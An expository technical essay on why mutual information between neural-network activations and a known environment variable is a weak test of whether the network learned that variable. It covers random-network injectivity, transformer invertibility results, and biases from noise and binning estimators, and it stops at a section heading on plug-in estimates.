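# Why mutual information between activations and a ground-truth variable is a weak test of recovery

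## The test and the quantity it uses

In information theory, mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. To find out what a neural network has learned, researchers sometimes measure the mutual information between its activations and a variable in the environment that produced the training data. This method works best in artificial environments, where the researcher wrote the rules and can look up the true value of every variable. Researchers usually interpret high mutual information to mean that the network has worked out the variable for itself. That inference is weaker than it looks, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because of how people compute mutual information.

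The test runs roughly like this:

1. Design an environment with a coarse summary variable in it. Call this the macrovariable, Z. In a simulated gas it might be the total energy; in a maze, the agent's position.
2. Train a network on what the environment emits, the input X, for some task that does not mention Z.
3. Freeze the network, run inputs through it, and record the activations T, meaning the numbers that a chosen layer produces for each input.
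4. From the recorded pairs of T and Z, estimate their mutual information, written I(T;Z).
5. If the value is close to the highest possible, conclude that the network recovered Z.

Recovery here means the network has learned to represent Z in a form its later computation can use. A network that only passes along an input from which someone could work out Z has not recovered Z.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) ran a careful version of this test in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. In one of their environments, the T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction and must turn up or down to find a treasure. Only the first observation indicates which turn is correct, so the agent has to remember it. The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it after every observation. The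 ground-truth variable is the belief, the probability distribution over the agent's possible situations given everything it has observed and done. The researchers knew the maze's rules, so they could compute the belief exactly. They trained the networks only to estimate the value of actions, and estimated the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs. It rose during training, along with the agents' scores, and they concluded that the networks had come to reproduce the belief filter, the rule that updates the belief as new observations arrive.

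Other fields use similar tests. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018), from particle physics, looks for individual neurons with high mutual information with the variables physicists use to tell two kinds of collision event apart. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) tabulates the mutual information between 420 internal variables of an image model and the eleven variables that fully specify each image in a synthetic motion dataset. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) perhaps interprets mutual information most ambitiously. Its stated aim is to find out which information a model uses in making its predictions, and claiming that a model uses information is stronger than claiming that it contains it.

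### Why look for a planted variable

Some of the interest in such tests comes from a conjecture about learning, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three claims. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary much smaller than the system itself. In his example, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use. The third, which he calls convergence, is that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. If convergence holds, people could expect to find familiar concepts inside AI systems, which would make it much easier to see what those systems are doing.

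Wentworth proposed testing convergence by training a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then looking for a learned model of those abstractions. He left open how to check efficiently whether a system had learned a particular abstraction. Mutual information is an obvious candidate for this check because it requires no guess about how the network encodes the variable.

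Whether different networks converge on the same representations is still an open question. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's programme, calls the evidence from machine learning mixed. Different image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but networks trained on the same group-theory task have learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of data. A test for recovery that every network passes can't settle the question, because running it on ten architectures would yield ten apparent recoveries whether or not the networks had converged.

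### What would count as recovery

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give more precise criteria for recovery. By their definition, a network contains a model of some aspect of the world if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute that aspect from the activations. They point out that if any function is allowed, success shows only that the input had enough information to reconstruct the variable and that the network did not destroy it. They call this "largely a statement about the data". Mutual information corresponds to this unrestricted case because its definition doesn't limit how complicated the function can be.

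Before they call a model "learned", they also require that no equally simple function can extract the same thing from the raw input. Suppose a simulated system has a state made of n numbers, and a network sees only one number per time step. Even finding the full state inside the network might not meet this requirement, because a theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, any window of 2n + 1 consecutive readings already contains a smooth, one-to-one copy of the state.

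A network can also fail to pick up a variable that the data contain. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, distinguishes whether a variable is identifiable from the training signals ("reachability") from whether a simple reader can find it in the trained network ("admission"). In one of her environments, a hidden coefficient governs how strongly each observation depends on the one before, so anyone with the whole sequence could estimate it. She did not find the coefficient anywhere she looked in a network trained to predict the next token, apparently because tracking it would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. When she added an output that had to predict the coefficient, it appeared in the network. Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory and notes that failing to find a variable does not show that the mutual information is zero. This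 matters for the test because a network can carry information about a variable without representing it in any form that a simple reader can find.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

In a small example environment, each input X is a string of eleven fair coin flips, written as bits. The macrovariable Z is their majority, which is 1 if six or more of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A second variable, J, is their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. A designer might build a summary like Z into an environment. J, which nobody designed as a summary, serves as a control.

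The entropy of a variable A measures how uncertain one is about it before seeing anything:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible values a. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. (Some papers use natural logarithms, and then the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) There are 2,048 possible strings, all equally likely, so H(X) = log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. Majority is 1 for exactly half of them, since eleven bits cannot tie and flipping all of them reverses the majority, so H(Z) = 1 bit. Parity also splits the strings in half, because flipping any single bit changes it, and H(J) = 1 bit.

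Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. It is computed by taking the entropy of A for each value of B and averaging these, weighted by how often each value occurs. Suppose someone sees only the first ten bits. The majority, Z, is then undecided only if those ten split five to five, which happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, and the last bit decides it. So H(Z | first ten bits) = 252/1,024, or about 0.25 bits. For the parity, J, the last bit can make the total odd or even whatever the first ten bits are, so H(J | first ten bits) is the full 1 bit.

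Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

It is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning B. The first ten bits carry about 0.75 bits of information about majority and none about parity. The eleven bits together leave no uncertainty about either, so

I(X;Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and I(X;J) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Mutual information is symmetric, so A provides as much information about B as B does about A. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. For discrete variables it cannot exceed the entropy of either one, and this limit is what "the highest possible" refers to in step 5. Researchers often prefer it to correlation because it detects any kind of dependence, including nonlinear dependence. For example, the parity of eleven bits has zero correlation with each individual bit, but the bits together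 determine the parity, so their mutual information with it equals its entropy.

### What processing can and cannot do to information

The data processing inequality concerns a chain of variables Z–X–T, in which T depends on Z only by way of X. Activations fit this description when the network receives X and has no other access to Z. The inequality states that

I(T;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

Anyone who has X can run the network on it and obtain T, so T cannot reveal anything about Z that X did not already reveal. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) state in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that a representation cannot convey more information than the original signal. Training can therefore reduce how much information about Z the network loses, but it cannot raise I(T;Z) above I(X;Z), the value for the raw input.

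A network loses no information about Z if the function f it computes is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. In that case I(f(X);Z) = I(X;Z), which course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list among the basic properties of mutual information. A one-to-one function can be reversed, so X and f(X) each determine the other and neither can be less informative about Z. This has little to do with understanding. Suppose an arbitrary fixed rule shuffles the 2,048 strings, so that each string stands for another one. Reading the majority off the shuffled string may now require a table with 2,048 entries, but the mutual information is still exactly 1 bit.

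A layer can preserve all the information about Z without being one-to-one. In the majority environment, I(T;Z) reaches 1 bit as long as the layer never gives the same activations to two strings with different majorities. Both a layer that outputs only the majority and a layer that copies its input meet this condition.

In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, an agent following the best policy visits 102 situations equally often, so the belief has an entropy of log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. The best agents' hidden states reached an estimated 6.5 bits of mutual information with the belief. But both the hidden state and the belief are determined by the history, meaning the full record of observations and actions, so the history already contains all 6.67 bits. A hidden state that stored this record in a lossless code would score as well as one that had computed the belief, so a high score can't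 show which the agent did.

Lambrechts and colleagues had other evidence that deserves more weight than how high the mutual information was. They added randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the reward, and found that information about these fell during training while information about the relevant variables rose. We would not expect that from plain storage. An agent's policy also affects which situations it visits, and therefore the maximum possible mutual information, so they repeated the measurement on histories from other policies, including a completely random one. The information still rose with training. Even so, when the T-Maze had four irrelevant variables, the hidden states carried more information about them than about the relevant ones because the irrelevant ones had more entropy, so ranking the variables by mutual information would have put the irrelevant ones first.

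*Learning ABCs* (2021) estimates the mutual information between image representations and the factors that generated the images, but it also notes the underlying difficulty that a deterministic network in general preserves all information.

### When a pass is evidence

In the eleven-bit environment, the raw input X has 1 bit of mutual information with both the majority Z and the parity J, the maximum possible, before any network processes it. Majority and parity are nearly unrelated, with I(Z;J) about 0.04 bits. A layer that held only the majority would therefore score 1 bit on Z and 0.04 on J, which would be an informative pattern. The input scores 1 bit on both, as it does on each of the more than 10⁶¹⁴ ways to divide the 2,048 strings into two equal halves.

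From here on, a test counts as strong if a network without recovery would probably fail it. The pass rate among networks with recovery also matters, but a high one is easy to arrange and tells us little by itself. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a network has recovered Z, and that every network with recovery passes. If 95% of networks without recovery also pass, a pass should raise the researcher's estimate to about 31%. If only 5% of them pass, it should raise the estimate to about 90%. The measured value of I(T;Z) could be the same in both cases, which differ only in how often networks without recovery pass. In the eleven-bit environment, a layer that only copies X always passes, for J as well as for Z.

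## Why an untrained network can pass

In many common kinds of network, random weights scramble the input without destroying any of its information. Even before training, the activations therefore determine everything the input determines, including the macrovariable.

### The proof

Let the activations be a function of the input, T = f(X), and suppose f is injective (another word for one-to-one) on the inputs that occur. In the discrete case, pick any value t that the layer can produce. Exactly one input x produces it, so learning that T = t amounts to learning that X = x. The remaining uncertainty about Z is the same either way, H(Z|T=t) = H(Z|X=x), and t occurs exactly as often as x does. Averaging over all the values gives H(Z|T) = H(Z|X), and therefore

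I(T;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|T) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = I(X;Z).

If the input determines Z, then H(Z|X) = 0 and I(T;Z) = H(Z), the highest possible value. For continuous variables, where some of these entropies are infinite, the same result follows from applying the data processing inequality from X to T and from T back to X.

The proof assumes only that f maps different inputs to different outputs, so it holds for any such f, whether its weights are trained or random.

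### Random weights keep inputs apart

Take the eleven coin flips and a single tanh unit with random weights. The unit multiplies each bit by a weight, adds up the results, and applies tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh is strictly increasing, two strings x and x′ give the same output only if their weighted sums are equal, which means

w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + w₁₁(x₁₁ − x′₁₁) = 0.

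For example, the string with ones only in the first two places gets the same value as the string with a single one in third place only if w₁ + w₂ = w₃. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, the probability of that is zero. The same is true of any other pair, because the corresponding equation confines the eleven weights to a ten-dimensional slice of an eleven-dimensional space, and that slice has no volume. There are 2,096,128 pairs of strings, and the probability that at least one pair shares a value is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which is zero. So with probability one, this unit gives each of the 2,048 strings a different value.

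A single number can hold eleven bits. If the weights were 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, the sum would be the string read as a binary number, from 0 to 2,047. Random weights also give each string its own sum, but the sums are unevenly spaced. A smooth function cannot map a whole eleven-dimensional region to one dimension without giving some points the same value, but it can give every point in a finite set a different value.

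The same argument applies to each layer of a deeper network. The first layer maps the 2,048 strings to a finite set of distinct activations, and the second layer's random weights keep those activations distinct for the same reason. Sigmoid units work too, because the sigmoid is also strictly increasing. All of this assumes exact arithmetic; on a computer, rounding can merge values that are very close together.

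So every layer of an untrained tanh network, whatever its depth and width, has 1 bit of mutual information with the majority Z and 1 bit with the parity J. If every network without recovery passes this way, a pass should not change the researcher's initial 30% estimate.

### Discrete and continuous variables

Since T is a function of X, H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). For an injective layer on a finite set of inputs, H(T) = H(X), which is 11 bits in the coin-flip environment. I(X;T) stays at 11 bits as the weights change, unless they reach one of the exceptional settings where two strings produce the same activations.

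Amjad and Geiger (2018) encountered this problem in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, when they studied whether one could train a classifier by making I(X;T) small and I(T;Y) large, where Y is the class label. With discrete inputs, both quantities change only when the network starts or stops mapping two inputs to the same activation. As functions of the weights they are flat with occasional jumps, so they give gradient descent no useful gradient. The same holds if one treats a dataset of N distinct examples as the whole distribution. An injective layer then has I(X;T) = log N, whatever process produced the data.

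For continuous inputs, Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem requires an input distribution that has a continuous part with a well-behaved density, and an activation function whose slope is never zero, such as tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU. With one input and one unit, the information is infinite because each further binary digit of T determines roughly one more binary digit of X, and an exact real number has infinitely many digits. Amjad and Geiger conclude that estimating I(X;T) from samples is ill-advised in this setting, because the estimate depends on the estimator and the dataset while the true value is infinite regardless.

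The test uses I(T;Z), which cannot exceed H(Z) when Z is discrete, so it stays finite even if the input is continuous. It can be infinite if Z is continuous. Suppose an environment emits a temperature as an exact real number, and the designer's macrovariable Z is that temperature. A single random tanh unit then has infinite mutual information with Z, so the criterion for passing, "close to the highest possible", is no longer meaningful.

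When inputs are continuous, a layer with fewer units than the input has dimensions must merge some inputs, so I(T;Z) can drop below I(X;Z) and an untrained network can fail the test. A tanh layer at least as wide as its input doesn't merge any, because a random matrix of that shape maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs with probability one.

Often the input does not fully determine Z, either because Z is hidden or because the environment adds noise. The ceiling is then I(X;Z), which may be well below H(Z). Suppose the designer defines Z as the majority of the eleven bits but flips it at random 10% of the time. H(Z) is still 1 bit, but the whole string leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Z, so I(X;Z) is about 0.53 bits. A layer with 0.53 bits has all the available information about Z, and so does an untrained layer, but a researcher who compares 0.53 bits with H(Z) may think that the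 network recovered about half of the variable. Noise also keeps the ceiling finite when the variables are continuous. If X is Z plus independent noise, and both Z and the noise are normally distributed, then I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + r), where r is the variance of Z divided by the variance of the noise. With r = 15 the ceiling is 2 bits.

### Networks built to be invertible

Random tanh layers are almost always injective, but Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier, the i-RevNet, that is injective by design. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes b on, possibly after a reversible rearrangement, and replaces a with a + F(b), where F stands for ordinary trained layers. To undo the block, one restores b, computes F(b) and subtracts it to get a, so F itself doesn't have to be invertible. Ordinary image networks shrink the image by discarding positions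 or keeping only the largest value in each patch. An i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which makes the image smaller but keeps every value.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions of their network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The larger version had a top-1 error of 24.7%, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet, but it needed 181 million parameters against the ResNet's 26 million. The smaller version, with 29 million parameters, had an error of 26.7%. They could reconstruct validation images from its last convolutional layer with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to machine precision. The network loses information only at the end, when it averages over positions and projects onto the classes.

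This means that I(T;Y), the information about the class label, is the same at every layer up to that point as in the raw pixels. But the label becomes easier to read with depth. On a subset of 100 classes, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the activations at each depth. Both became steadily more accurate with depth, with the biggest jump over the last three layers.

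Preserved information can also be very faint. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how the activations respond to small changes in a typical image. Of roughly 150,000 independent directions of change, the strongest 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total response and the strongest 10,000 for 97%. Changes in the remaining directions survive only as tiny differences in the activations, but mutual information still includes them in full.

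Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, used invertible networks to ask whether mutual information explains the success of a popular way of training without labels. In that method, two encoders process two views of the same data, and training maximises an estimate of the mutual information between their outputs. They cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and gave each half its own encoder, using an architecture that is invertible whatever its weights. The true mutual information between the two outputs was therefore fixed, and equal to the mutual information between the two halves of the image. Even so, the estimate rose during training. So did the accuracy of a linear classifier that tried to name the digit from the encoded top half, which climbed past the 85% or so that the same classifier reaches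 on raw pixels. (Ordinary networks trained directly on the labels reach about 94%.)

They then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make the linear classifier's job as hard as possible. The encoder started close to the identity function, so the classifier's accuracy began at the 85% baseline, and it fell during training. Both encoders preserve all the information about the digit that was in the top half of the image. Tschannen and colleagues note that a lossless image format such as PNG could illustrate the same point, since the compressed file holds the whole picture but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits.

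Their other experiments suggest that even the estimated value is a poor guide. They trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to the same estimated mutual information, and the convolutional encoder's output still gave clearly better classification, although the two architectures do equally well when trained on labels. In another run, they started from an encoder close to the identity, which already maximises the true mutual information, and trained it for a higher estimate, which made it steadily harder to invert. Raising the estimate improved a property that was useful for classification but was not mutual information.

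Amjad and Geiger give a small example of what mutual information fails to measure. Inputs fall into four equally likely regions, alternately of class 0 and class 1, and two networks each map them to a single number. Both outputs carry the full 1 bit of information about the class. If the final decision depends only on whether the number exceeds 0.5, the first network's decision keeps the full bit. The second network's decision keeps none, because its outputs on each side of the threshold are split equally between the classes. A researcher could recover the class from the second network with a more elaborate rule, but a downstream computation that only applies that threshold could not.

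### Language models

A transformer language model contains attention, normalisation and many other parts that can merge inputs, so the one-unit proof does not apply directly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a similar result for it. They consider decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots, in which each position can draw only on earlier text. The theorem assumes the following:

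- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic in the parameters, which roughly means that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Tanh and the common GELU activation qualify, and ReLU does not.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve or a uniform distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The result also holds for training on random batches.

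Then, with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, both before and after training.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as the flat slice in the one-unit case. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can make the last state depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, the weights can make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ.

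The argument must be extended to cover training, because trained weights are no longer a random draw. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient descent step may stretch or bend the space of possible weights but flattens it almost nowhere, so it cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The weights therefore still have a density after each step and avoid the collisions with probability one.

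They also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code through six language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states, and found no match. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again found none. However, the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

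The theorem has exceptions, but most occur only if someone builds them on purpose. If two tokens have the same embedding vector, prompts that differ only in those tokens produce identical activations. The proof also doesn't cover non-smooth components or low-precision weights, although tests on models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights found no collisions.

Because the map is injective, it can in principle be inverted, and Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this. It needs the activations at every position of a chosen layer. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces them, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. It needs at most one pass through the vocabulary per token, and it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered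 every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. Recovering the prompt from the last position's activations alone should also be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

A follow-up paper, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), shows that the effort needed to extract information can vary widely even when all of it is present. Słowikowski and Majewski inverted GPT-2's last layer with a different search, which first optimises a continuous stand-in for each token and then picks a real one. The activations and the mutual information were the same throughout, but the results depended on the search. With a small search budget, it recovered 35% of ten-token web prompts exactly, and only 10% of Wikipedia prompts. A larger budget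 raised the figure for web prompts to 66.9%, and the largest raised it to 97.5%. The failures were mostly common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. In the paper's comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as good for interpretability because when a probe fails to find something, the reason cannot be that the information is missing. But injectivity also lets an untrained transformer pass the mutual information test. The mutual information between its last-token state and any variable the prompt determines, such as the chess position after a list of moves, equals the variable's full entropy.

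The same proof idea probably covers the recurrent networks that Lambrechts and colleagues tested in the T-Maze. For two different histories of equal length, it is easy to find one setting of the weights that gives them different hidden states. In exact arithmetic, the information about the belief would then have been at its maximum before training, whatever policy the agent followed, so it could not have risen. The estimate rose anyway. As in the experiments of Tschannen and colleagues, the variable probably became easier for the estimator to read, perhaps partly because training reduced rounding errors that had obscured the early observations. That may be a more interesting finding than a rise in mutual information would have been.

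### Do random networks throw information away?

The test would be strong if randomly initialised networks discarded nearly all information, because finding Z in the activations would then be good evidence that training had put it there. *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (johnswentworth, 2023) raises this hypothesis without defending it, suggesting that neural networks start out in a "scarce channels" regime. Carrying a piece of information from one end of such a network to the other would require training to adjust every part along the way, so channels would form only where the task rewards them and would be as small as possible. The information that travels far inside the network would then match the information that travels far in the environment, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

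Erik Jenner replied in the comments with a counterexample. Take a network whose layers all have the same width as the input and whose activation function is reversible. A random square matrix is invertible with probability one, so the whole network is invertible, and the mutual information between input and output is as high as it can be. Real networks often have layers narrower than the input, but Jenner argued that in that case the narrowness would be responsible for any loss, and the randomness would not. His own view was that a random network does not pass information around in an easily usable form, that mutual information does not capture this, and that some other measure would have to. (He linked to a paper on V-information, which measures what a limited reader can extract.)

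johnswentworth agreed that this was probably basically right. He added that mutual information might still work if one treats the weights as unknown, though he doubted that one could compute it and thought something else would probably be more useful.

A commenter called MadHatter estimated the mutual information between the activations of a randomly initialised model the size of GPT-2 Small and those of the trained GPT-2, approximating both as Gaussian. The estimates fell from about 142 in the first layer to about 98 in the last, which is high for a network that discards nearly all information about its input. But they shrank as he used more data, and he could not tell how much of them was approximation error, so they are only weak evidence that the untrained network preserves information.

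Treating the weights as unknown means computing I(X;T) for a reader who knows how the weights were drawn but not their values. The proofs in this section assume a reader who has the weights. The eleven coin flips show how large the difference can be. Suppose the flips are coded as −1 and +1 and fed into one layer of tanh units without biases, with weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. A reader who has the weights can recover all 11 bits. For a reader without them, each unit's weighted sum is a draw from a normal distribution whose width depends only on the length of the input vector. Every string has the same length, √11, so all 2,048 strings produce the same distribution of activations, and I(X;T) is exactly 0.

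If one codes the flips as 0 and 1 instead, the length depends on the number of ones. One can then read that number from a wide layer, because the activations spread out more when there are more ones, but not the positions of the ones. The number of ones has an entropy of about 2.8 bits, so I(X;T) cannot exceed 2.8 of the 11 bits, however wide the layer. Under this definition the random network discards most of its input, much as johnswentworth suggested. But the number of ones determines both the majority and the parity, so an untrained layer with a few thousand units would have close to 1 bit of mutual information with each and would still pass.

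The proposal can therefore report either zero information or a pass, depending on how the designer represents a coin flip. It also assumes a reader who doesn't know the weights, whereas the network's later layers work with one particular set of earlier weights, as does a researcher with the trained model on disk. After training, someone also has to specify the distribution the weights came from, either by training many networks from scratch with different random seeds or by adopting a theoretical model of what training produces, and the result will depend on that choice.

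### What a low value can rule out

Some layers do lose information, and the test is useful for them. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so inputs that make every unit in a layer output zero become indistinguishable. Pooling replaces a group of activations with their average or maximum. A layer of ten sign units, which output only −1 or +1, can produce at most 1,024 patterns, so it must map some of the 2,048 strings to the same pattern.

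If the true value of I(T;Z) is low in such a layer, the layer has not recovered Z, because no later computation that uses only T can get back what T lacks. By Fano's inequality, if a layer has only 0.5 bits of information about a variable like the majority, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, any predictor that uses only that layer will be wrong at least 11% of the time. This conclusion applies only to the layer measured, since many networks have connections that carry the input around a layer. An estimator can also miss a dependence that exists, so a low estimate alone does not show that the layer failed to recover Z.

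A high value does not show that a layer has recovered the variable, even if the layer can lose information. A ReLU unit that outputs the number of ones minus five, or zero if that is negative, keeps the full bit about the majority but only about 0.52 bits about the parity, as we would hope from a layer that had picked out the majority. But enough lossy units can together preserve all the information in the input. Three hundred sign units with random weights will almost certainly give each of the 2,048 strings a different pattern, and that layer has 1 bit of mutual information with the majority and 1 bit with the parity without any training.

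## Noise, precision and binning

In exact mutual information, activations that differ only in the fifteenth decimal place are as distinct as activations of −1 and +1. Researchers who want a finite value that can change during training therefore ignore differences below some size. They either add random noise to the activations or use binning, which means dividing each activation's range into intervals and recording only which interval it falls in. With both methods, the result depends on the size they choose.

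### One neuron with noise

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, work through the simplest case. A single neuron receives a number x and outputs

T = tanh(wx + b) + ε,

where w is the weight, b is the bias, and ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation β. The input is −3, −1, 1 or 3, with equal probability. The label is −1 for the first three values and 1 for the last. They trained the neuron by gradient descent to output the label, with β = 0.01.

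Without noise, T has 2 bits of information about x whenever w is not zero, because four inputs give four different outputs. With noise, each input produces a bell curve of possible outputs, and an observer can tell two inputs apart only if their curves barely overlap. The information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. (If the clusters hold different numbers of inputs, it is the entropy of cluster membership, which is a little lower.)

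The neuron starts with w = 0, so all four curves coincide and the information is zero. As w grows, the curves separate. The neuron also learns a bias of about −2.3w, which places the steep part of the tanh between the inputs 1 and 3. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 all lie below the steep part, so as w keeps growing, their outputs approach −1 and their curves merge. In Goldfeld and colleagues' plot, the information rises at first and then dips twice, around epochs 1,000 and 10,000, as first one curve and then another merges with the curve for −3.

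The table gives the information about x, in bits, for four values of w with the bias at −2.3w.

| w | Outputs before noise, for x = −3, −1, 1, 3 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.920, −0.757, −0.371, 0.207 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.99995, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1.0000, −1.0000, −0.9992, 0.970 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2 |

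The two noise columns also show the effect of rescaling the activations. Suppose we multiply the neuron's output by 100 before adding noise and divide the next layer's weight on it by 100. The next layer receives the same signal, and the noise-free information is still 2 bits because multiplying by 100 is one-to-one. But noise of 0.01 is now a hundred times smaller relative to the output, equivalent to moving from the β = 0.01 column to the β = 0.0001 column. At w = 1, the measured information rises from 1.5 to 2 bits, although the neuron distinguishes its inputs exactly as before.

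*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reports that the largest activations in a ReLU network could differ by up to a factor of 100 between layers and between epochs. If the same level of noise is added to every layer, part of any difference in information between two layers may only reflect how large their activations are.

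The noise level can even change the direction of the trend. Goldfeld and colleagues found that with a large enough β, the curves for −3, −1 and 1 overlap whatever the weight, so the information only rises as the two classes move apart, and the dips never appear. (Whether such dips are a general feature of training is the subject of the dispute over compression, which a later section covers.)

Noise does improve the recovery test in one way, because a neuron can now fail it. At w = 3 and β = 0.01, the output has 0.81 bits of information about the label, which is the label's full entropy. Another variable, which groups −3 with 1 and −1 with 3, has an entropy of 1 bit, but the noisy output has only 0.31 bits of information about it. Without noise, the output would have full information about both variables. So at this scale the measurement separates the variable that the neuron learned from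 one that it didn't.

### Estimating information under noise

For one neuron with four inputs, anyone can compute the information by numerical integration. A layer of several units needs samples, and Goldfeld and colleagues designed an estimator for networks that add normal noise of known size to every hidden unit:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the layer's activations before its own noise enters.
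2. Place a bell curve of width β on each recorded point and average the curves. The entropy of this mixture approximates the entropy of T.
3. Repeat this for each input separately, running the same input many times so that the noise in earlier layers varies, and subtract the average of these entropies.

The mixture's entropy has no closed-form expression, so the estimator approximates it by drawing random points from the mixture and averaging the negative logarithm of its density at those points. Knowing the noise helps a lot because the shape of each bell curve doesn't have to be estimated from data.

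Even so, estimation takes many samples. The guaranteed error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that every estimator for this problem needs exponentially many samples in the worst case. One of their test networks had twelve binary inputs and hidden layers that narrowed from ten units to three. To guarantee an average error of about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the vertical scale of their plot, the bound requires 4·10⁹ samples, which was more than they could feasibly use. They reduced the number step by step and settled on 4·10⁶, above which the results no longer changed.

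That check is reasonable but not conclusive because, as they note in an appendix, estimates can agree closely with each other and still be far from the truth. With noise around 0.1, the worst-case bias stays appreciable unless the number of samples is at least about 2^(0.99d) for a layer of d units, which is 6·10²⁹ for 100 units. The accuracy they aimed for, 0.8 nats or about 1.15 bits, would also be too coarse for many recovery tests, since a macrovariable like the majority of eleven coin flips has only 1 bit of entropy.

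### Binning

Binning takes much less computation. With m bins for each of d units, the layer's activations fall into one of m^d cells, and the researcher treats the cell as a discrete variable. For a deterministic network, the mutual information between the input and the cell equals the cell's entropy, which is at most d·log m and, for a dataset of N distinct inputs, at most log N.

The number of bins has a large effect on the estimate. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks of the same design and estimated the information with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The estimates of information about both the input and the label rose with the number of bins. With very small bins, the estimate reaches the constant log N, where N is the number of samples. The analyst can therefore choose between a value distorted by binning and one that gives no information about the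 network.

With 30 bins on a ReLU network, Lorenzen and colleagues obtained estimates in which a later layer had more information about the label than an earlier one. This violates the data processing inequality, which the true values must satisfy if each layer receives only the output of the layer before. The estimates can violate it because each layer is binned separately. Two inputs with slightly different activations may land in the same cell in the first layer, and the second layer can amplify the difference until they land in different cells. The binned second layer is then not a function of the binned first layer, so the inequality doesn't apply.

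Goldfeld and colleagues argue that binned entropy is best understood as a measure of how tightly activations cluster. The more the activations spread out, the more cells they occupy and the higher the entropy. In their noisy networks, binned entropy and mutual information had different values but rose and fell together. Clustering is worth measuring, but unlike mutual information, it depends on the distances between activations.

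### The plug-in estimate and its bias

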